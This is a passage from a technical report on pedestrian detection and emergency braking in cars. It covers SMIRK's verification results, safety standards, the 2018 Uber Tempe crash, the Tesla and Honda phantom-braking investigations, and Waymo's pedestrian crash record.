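| Internal test | a woman in casual clothes, a man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification | a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

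Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the verification tests. The tests were fairer than most benchmarks because they included children, construction workers, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the development set. But everything else in the test images resembled the development data. Less than 2% of the development images had no person in them, and nearly all of those showed an empty road. The only non-human object available for training was the cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of the images.

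The developers set the confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the limit of 0.001 FPPI on images they had held back from the development set. On the internal test images within 80 metres, the detector produced 0.0042 FPPI, about four times the limit, mostly because of cones, which were new to it.

Even that figure makes the detector look better than it was. About 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, and the detector reported at most one box per image, so there were few opportunities for a false alarm. Even if it had reported a pedestrian in every image, its FPPI would have been only about 0.03. By the paper's counts, the detector reported a pedestrian in 16% of the images without one in the internal test and 7% in the verification test. These rates are a better guide to false braking than the FPPI for a detector that runs only when the radar has already found an object.

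### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

The out-of-distribution check is meant to catch these errors. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers (1,024 in this case) and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The developers trained it only on development images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x is the input with n values and x′ the rebuilt version, the error is:

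$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

SMIRK rejects the input if E is above 0.004. It applies this check only to objects at least 10 metres away because the results on close-up images were highly unreliable. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object in all later images.

The next table shows the verification results. The first row gives correct detections as a share of all images, including the few without a pedestrian.

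| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0.00015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check rejected every shape. Within 80 metres, false positives fell from 330 to 23, most of which were badly fitting boxes around distant children. These errors would not have caused false braking.

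The check caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of these, or 92%. The detector itself missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images, but the check rejected many of its correct detections, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the development images.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The paper specifies that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The system with the check fails this requirement, with a measured rate of 2.3%, but the results section compares that rate with a limit of 3% and doesn't explain the difference.

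The other doubt is whether SMIRK meets the limit for the construction worker. The team applied the limits separately to children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They did not report the same calculation for the worker. If he appears in as many nearby images as the child does, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of them, above the 7% limit. This does not show in the average over all three figures. In a real car, such a system would be less likely to brake for people who work on the road.

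The team also tested the complete system in the simulator. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 scenarios with a shape in the car's path, it never braked. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with speeds and distances changed by up to 10% and found no failures.

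Together, that makes 26 runs with a shape and no false braking. If SMIRK braked wrongly in a share r of such encounters, the chance of seeing none in 26 independent runs would be:

$$(1-r)^{26}$$

This stays above 5% as long as r is below about 11%. The tests therefore can't rule out a false-braking rate of one in ten encounters, even for plain shapes on an empty country road.

### Why the check may not help in a new city

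An unfamiliar object is the only unusual thing in SMIRK's simulated images, whereas in a new city the buildings, the light and people's clothes may be unfamiliar too. The autoencoder takes only about 30,700 input values, compared with more than a million in the full camera image, so the system must shrink or crop the image first. Unless the crop follows a person's outline exactly, some background remains. A pedestrian in front of a shop window could therefore have a high reconstruction error even if the detector recognises the person easily.

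Raising the error threshold would keep more of these pedestrians but also more of the bollards, because the check measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether it shows a person. It also can't reject a poster of a person if the autoencoder reconstructs the poster as well as it reconstructs a real person.

The consequences of a rejection also depend on who is driving. With SMIRK, a rejection leaves the driver in the same position as in a car without emergency braking. A driverless car can't ignore an unfamiliar object in its path, so it needs another response, such as slowing down until its sensors provide better evidence.

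Borg and colleagues list the weakness of simulated negative examples among their main lessons. The verification set contained 6,172 images without a pedestrian, equivalent to about ten minutes of video. A developer could add objects such as bollards, statues and shop windows to the simulator, but only if somebody had thought of them.

### Hazards without a fault

When a car brakes for a bollard, every part may be working as designed. The camera takes a clear picture, the computer runs the network correctly and the brakes respond. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions and doesn't cover this case well. ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of the intended function. It also covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate attacks.

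Under ISO 21448, a developer first identifies what the system could do wrong and how much harm would follow. If the risk is too high, the developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a bollard of a certain shape, and changes the system or restricts where it may operate. The developer then tests the system in known hazardous situations (verification), and searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the car is to encounter them (validation). The developer adds any newly found situations to the known ones and repeats the process.

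This fits the problem of unfamiliar streets well, because moving to a new city creates new triggering conditions without changing the system. But the standard lets each company decide what evidence is enough. SMIRK's team chose its own limits of 7% and 0.001, and another company could follow the same process with different numbers.

### The official tests and the date of the US rule

Governments test the whole car on a track instead of counting a detector's bounding boxes. In 2024, NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the main requirements. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also detect pedestrians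 in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

The pedestrian tests use mannequins that cross the car's path, stand in the lane, or walk along it. In another test, a child-sized mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November amendment, corrected an error in that last test.

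There are only two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car passes if the system adds less than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

UN Regulation 152 is the equivalent for cars and vans in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply UN vehicle rules. Its pedestrian test uses a child-sized dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h. The regulation deals with false braking mainly through a design requirement. Manufacturers must design the system to avoid emergency braking where a driver would see no impending collision, and demonstrate this in a safety assessment.

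Carmakers do not yet have to meet the US standard, and the deadline may change. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one, although the headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final.

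The agency gives technical reasons for the delay. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also fears that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles in time and would then be barred from selling them. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to block the rule, and the case is still pending. The association argues that, without major changes, the standard would make cars brake unpredictably (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

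### What a fixed set of scenes can show

A car that hits the mannequin on a clear test track is unlikely to do better on a crowded street, so failing these tests suggests that the car will also perform poorly elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence of good performance, because the tests cover only a few known figures at known speeds against a plain background. Manufacturers also know the scenes in advance and can tune their systems to them, much as researchers fitted pedestrian detectors to the benchmarks they competed on.

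The tests are least informative about false alarms in a new city. Neither of the two US scenes contains anything that looks like a person. One has a steel plate, which reflects radar strongly, and the other has a gap between parked cars, which tests whether the system predicts the car's path correctly. A camera-based detector could pass both even if it mistook every bollard and poster in a city for a pedestrian. The agency may be aware of this limitation, since it asks in its 2026 proposal for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

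More scenes would help only with objects that someone has already recognised as a problem. To find the others, a developer has to drive in the new city. The system can run there without control of the brakes and record each moment when it would have braked, and people can then check the recordings. If false braking occurs at random and a car drives N hours without any, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing that false braking happens less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a case, and the result applies only to streets and weather like those in which the car drove.

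## The 2018 Tempe crash and the cost of suppressing false alarms

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, tried to prevent false braking by making its test cars wait one second before any emergency braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data and video.

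The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Uber's system was driving, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lights.

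### How the system predicted movement

Uber's system combined data from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

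The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new.

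### The last six seconds

The table shows how the system classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The radar produced the first entry and the lidar all the others.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Motion history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other | none | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | discarded | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | kept since 4.2 | along the lane to the car's left |
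| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | discarded at each change | stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | discarded | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | kept since 2.6 | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | discarded | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | discarded | fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. When it kept one class long enough to build up a short history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, like traffic. Each time the class changed, it predicted that she would stay where she was, which would also have kept her out of the car's path.

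At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer to the right of an object it now treated as stationary. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so this plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds, the system could no longer steer around her, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

A rough calculation from the report's measurements shows that the discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision nearly four seconds before impact. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at about 1.75 metres per second. At that speed, she would reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the car and still be in it when the car arrived. A straight line through these two positions would have predicted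 this, whatever class the system gave her.

### A failure after detection

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system kept tracking her until the crash. It failed to classify her correctly, to predict her path and, in the last 1.2 seconds, to brake.

The crash is weak evidence about image detectors in unfamiliar places. The NTSB's timeline gives no confidence scores and doesn't show what the cameras contributed to each classification, so nobody can tell from it whether a camera-based detector would have missed the pedestrian. Uber had also mapped the route in detail, and its cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so the street was familiar. People pushing bicycles at night may have been rare in the training data, but the NTSB's report doesn't describe that data.

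The dashboard video that Uber released can't settle the question either. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) describes a test of several detectors on this video. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than it suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a person in dark clothes at the edge of the road 637 feet (194 metres) before the point of impact.

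The case shows that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist can matter, even though a car has to brake for both, because Uber's system used the class to help predict the path. A pedestrian at the edge of a bicycle lane and a cyclist riding along it can be in the same place now but in different places two seconds later.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). When the system registered an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during this second, but the system gave no signal that suppression had begun.

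Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The report doesn't say how often such alarms occurred. It lists 25 crashes between September 2016 and March 2018 in which another vehicle hit the back of an Uber test car in autonomous mode, but it doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of them.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the system checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, and never braked hard just to make the collision less severe.

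These rules made the car unlikely to brake hard for a real obstacle. The delay began only when the car needed to brake harder than its limits allowed. If the obstacle stayed in the path, the car would need to brake even harder a second later, so the system would no longer attempt to prevent the collision. It could brake hard after the delay only if the collision had become easier to avoid, for example because the pedestrian had moved.

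In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The system then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had already slowed from about 45 to 40.5 mph, mostly for a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

### How much the delay cost

Uber's delay applied to every emergency, real or false, whereas retraining by box re-ranking is meant to lower the scores of false boxes only. At this speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. The delay's effect on the crash depends on how the car would have braked without it.

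Suppose the car is travelling at speed v and its deceleration builds up at a rate j to a maximum a, which takes a time t = a/j. The distance it needs to stop is:

$$d=vt-\frac{jt^3}{6}+\frac{\left(v-\tfrac{1}{2}jt^2\right)^2}{2a}$$

With Uber's limits, t is 1.4 seconds. At 19.8 metres per second, its speed shortly before the emergency, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within those limits. It therefore had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. At that moment, the system still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

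At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left to travel. The next table shows what immediate braking at that point could have achieved, estimated from the report's speeds.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time | 31 to 35 mph |
| Same maximum, but a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| The full 0.92 g available on that road, applied instantly | stops just short |

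Removing only the delay would therefore have made a small difference, because the jerk limit kept braking force from building quickly. The last row slightly overstates what braking could have achieved, since no real car reaches full braking force instantly. Even so, Uber's limits prevented most of the braking that was still possible. Losing the motion history did more harm than the delay, since keeping it could have given the system time to stop without an emergency.

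Streetsblog USA (May 2018) relayed a claim from two anonymous sources that Uber had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. The NTSB's final report doesn't confirm this. Uber's software treated every "other" object as stationary, which could have had a similar effect even if no one adjusted a threshold.

### The factory braking system

Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, said Uber had disabled them to reduce erratic behaviour. The final report gives different reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

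Volvo simulated what its system might have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The driver would have received a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

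These results may be too favourable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also says the system works for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduces speed by at most 28 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, and a reduction of 28 mph would have left it at about 15 mph, not below 10. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives Volvo's results some support. It used the same car model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

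The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one Uber had switched off.

### The operator and the probable cause

Because both forms of hard braking were unavailable, Uber relied on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

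The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking would have prevented the crash if it had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. Braking could probably have begun later and still prevented the crash. The calculation appears to require as much time before the impact as the car takes to stop, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking than at constant speed.

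Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that it had reviewed any footage of this operator before the crash. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people get worse at monitoring an automated system the more reliably it works.

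The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

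Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking because the NTSB itself describes the loss of attention as a predictable result of repeated, uneventful trips. This is a strong criticism of the design, because a safeguard that depends on constant attention can't be expected to catch a failure that comes once in thousands of trips, especially if the system sounds no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. But ordinary lapses of attention don't explain watching television throughout a trip. The NTSB does not determine legal responsibility. According to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family.

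### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's motion history when the object's class changed, and to allow the goal of crossing the road to be assigned to a pedestrian anywhere. It had also removed action suppression in steps and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The car would now brake hard even if braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, after which Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on during testing. Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation.

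Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system. It also recommended that NHTSA require every developer to submit a safety assessment before testing, and that NHTSA evaluate each one. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit, but does not list the recommendations to NHTSA as closed.

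Uber ran the data from the crash through its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber knew which case the software had to pass, so the result shows that the changes fixed this failure but is little evidence that they would prevent others.

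Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the delay, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the system has more time to check a doubtful object before it must brake hard.

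## What public-road records show: false braking and driverless cars in new cities

The records from public roads are much larger than those from Uber's one-mile test loop. Owners of ordinary cars complain to NHTSA when their cars brake for no apparent reason, and companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to the agency. Neither record includes a count of detector errors, so each gives only indirect evidence of how well detectors work on unfamiliar streets.

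### Tesla: thousands of reports and no crashes

Tesla owners use the term "phantom braking" for when a car suddenly slows on a highway with a clear lane ahead while a driver-assistance feature such as cruise control is on. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints from the previous nine months, none of which reported a crash. Owners wrote that the braking often happened repeatedly in a single trip.

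NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), owners had sent the agency 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own, still with no crashes or injuries. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 0.34 g, more than the official false-activation tests allow. But those tests apply to automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treats as separate from the features in these complaints.

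NHTSA didn't identify a single cause. Many complaints described fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface, so the software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. Some of Tesla's data also matched the timing of the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

A 2022 press report in the AI Incident Database also links the complaints to the loss of radar. Owners had filed 107 complaints in three months, after 34 in the previous 22 months. But Tesla had recalled a version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2021 because an update caused false emergency braking, and complaints rose sharply after the recall. The rise could come from the loss of radar, new software or publicity.

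Publicity clearly affects how many reports NHTSA receives. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) counted 758 reports, more than twice as many as when it announced the investigation eleven weeks earlier. Tesla released software updates in February and March of that year, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but some owners may have stopped reporting a familiar problem. NHTSA also notes that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no defect.

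### Honda: hard braking and alleged crashes

The Honda investigations concern automatic emergency braking itself. When the first began in 2022, NHTSA had 278 complaints about CR-V and Accord cars, including six alleged crashes. In April 2024, the agency moved the case to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, and added newer cars. By then it had 1,294 complaints. Including reports from other sources, NHTSA listed 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. If these counts are consistent, at least 46 of the reported injury incidents involved no crash, and the braking may have caused those injuries.

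A second investigation covers the Insight and Passport models. The table gives the latest published figures for all three investigations. The number of CR-V and Accord cars and the total number of reports about them come from CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. The Insight and Passport figures come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

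| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 | about 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Reports from all sources, without duplicates | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Alleged crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Incidents with injuries | 0 | 93 | 2 or 3 |
| Status | closed June 2026 | apparently still open | apparently still open |

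NHTSA's summary is inconsistent about the number of injury incidents involving the Insight and Passport, giving both two and three. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), a page on a car-complaints website, lists that case as pending, with no recall. The evidence for the CR-V and Accord is weaker. Gear Crushers' *Honda Sued Over Phantom Braking in CR-V and Accord* described the investigation as ongoing in 2026.

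The size of the speed drop may explain why Honda owners report crashes and Tesla owners don't. Suppose the driver behind copies the braking exactly, but after a delay of τ seconds. If the car in front loses speed Δv, the gap between the two cars shrinks by:

$$\tau\,\Delta v$$

In a typical Tesla event, the car slows by 15 mph (6.7 metres per second). If the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of 29 metres, which is enough. But if a car brakes from 40 mph to a standstill, the same delay would shrink the gap by 27 metres, and a driver one second behind has only 18. That driver must brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it. Some early Honda complaints described large changes in speed.

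Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners wrote that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In 2026, Honda won a class-action trial over the older cars. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, the company argued that a braking system can be imperfect without being legally defective. The verdict doesn't establish how often the cars brake with nothing in the way.

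In July 2026, Honda issued new braking software for 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords. The dealer bulletin *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026) attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, Honda (2026) replaced the bulletin with a version that describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows. The software version numbers stayed the same. Neither bulletin identifies the objects or scenes that made the cars brake.

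### Why complaints rarely identify the trigger

Owners file these complaints voluntarily and describe what happened in their own words. NHTSA looks for trends in the complaints and can then require the manufacturer to supply data, as it did with Tesla in 2022 and 2024.

VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11579196* reproduces one complaint about a 2024 CR-V, with fields for the model, component, state, and any crash, fire or injury. The owner writes that the car was going through an intersection at about 25 mph when it braked almost to a stop, with the next car about five car lengths ahead. The camera may have mistaken something at the corner for a pedestrian, or the system may have misjudged the distance to the car ahead. An owner can't tell which, because the driver sees only that the road is clear.

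To identify what triggered the braking, an investigator would need the camera image, the detector's class and score for each object, and the readings from any other sensor. The complaint contains none of these. Most Tesla complaints involve highway driving, but a false pedestrian detection could still be the cause, since a detector can report a pedestrian when no one is nearby.

Complaint counts are also an unreliable measure of how often cars brake falsely. An owner may complain only once about a weekly problem, and complaints don't include how far the car drove without trouble. Tesla had about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA, while Honda had about four for the Insight and Passport, so comparing complaint counts between brands would be misleading.

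### Cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating the opposite failure, in which a camera misses a real hazard. In an engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras, detects when poor visibility has degraded its view and warns the driver early enough. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images addressed a similar problem in simulation. On the road, the driver also needs time to look up, understand the scene and brake.

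The failure can be fatal, but public records often don't show its cause. *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the system had failed to detect the person, predicted the wrong path or braked too late.

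### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes the largest crash record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. US rules require the company to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, so other researchers can check its counts against a public database.

Waymo counts 7 crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, 93% fewer than the 93 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Chance alone can't explain a gap this large, even with so few crashes. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 14.4 around the count of 7. If the estimate of 93 is exactly right, the corresponding interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%.

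Waymo bases the figure for human drivers on police records for similar cars on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It then adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% lower.

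Waymo's charts show pedestrian crashes only for all its cities combined, but it offers a breakdown by city as a download. The charts also compare cities on crashes in which anyone was hurt. The table gives these injury crashes per million miles, with intervals calculated from Waymo's rounded rates using the same Poisson method. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of expected injury crashes in every city.

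| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference | Pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% | 16 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% | 50 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% | 15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% | 6 |
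| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% | 5 |

The percentage reductions are a poor measure of how well the system transfers between cities. Waymo's crash rate varies much less than the human rate, so the reduction tends to be larger where people crash often. Atlanta has one of the largest reductions, although Waymo's rate there is higher than in three of the other cities. The interval for that rate is so wide that Atlanta could be the safest or the most dangerous of the five cities for Waymo's cars.

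More than half of the pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers are in San Francisco, so the 93% figure mostly reflects a city where Waymo has driven for years. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about five. Having no pedestrian injury crashes there would be consistent with a 93% reduction, but a system with only a 70% reduction would also have a 22% chance of having none.

The newest cities don't appear in these comparisons, because Waymo includes a city only when its cars have driven enough miles there. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in June. Snow is rare in all five cities, so the results provide almost no evidence about detecting people in a snowstorm.

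### An independent comparison

An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had significantly fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers, a reduction of 92% according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction has stayed about the same while the distance covered has grown almost fivefold.

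The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. These figures cover all such crashes, with no separate comparison for pedestrians.

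The Austin result is weak evidence of trouble in a new city because it rests on very little driving, about 555,000 miles according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers across the whole study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would be expected to have about two over that distance. One crash more or fewer would have changed the result completely.

IIHS also found that a larger share of crashes happened in the dark for Waymo than for human drivers, although some of Waymo's sensors don't need visible light, as TechSpot reported. Waymo could still crash less often at night than people do. Suppose human drivers have 70 crashes by day and 30 in the dark, and driverless cars have 18 by day and 12 in the dark over the same miles. The share in the dark is 40% for driverless cars and 30% for human drivers, but driverless cars have less than half as many crashes in the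 dark. To judge night-time detection, researchers would also need to know how many miles each group drove in the dark.

Waymo's figures may also reflect some needless braking. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. This was the smallest reduction for any crash type in the comparison. A car that brakes without reason should be hit from behind more often, but so should a car that brakes promptly for real hazards. The published totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo was struck from those in which it struck another car, or give the reason for braking. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as a collision between two cars behind it.

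### Wayve: one model in many countries

Waymo was still testing in Austin during the IIHS study and had not yet opened its full public service there. Its cars drive only on roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Wayve, a British developer that licenses its driving software to carmakers, uses no high-definition maps. It trains a single neural network on driving data from many countries to try to avoid mapping each new place.

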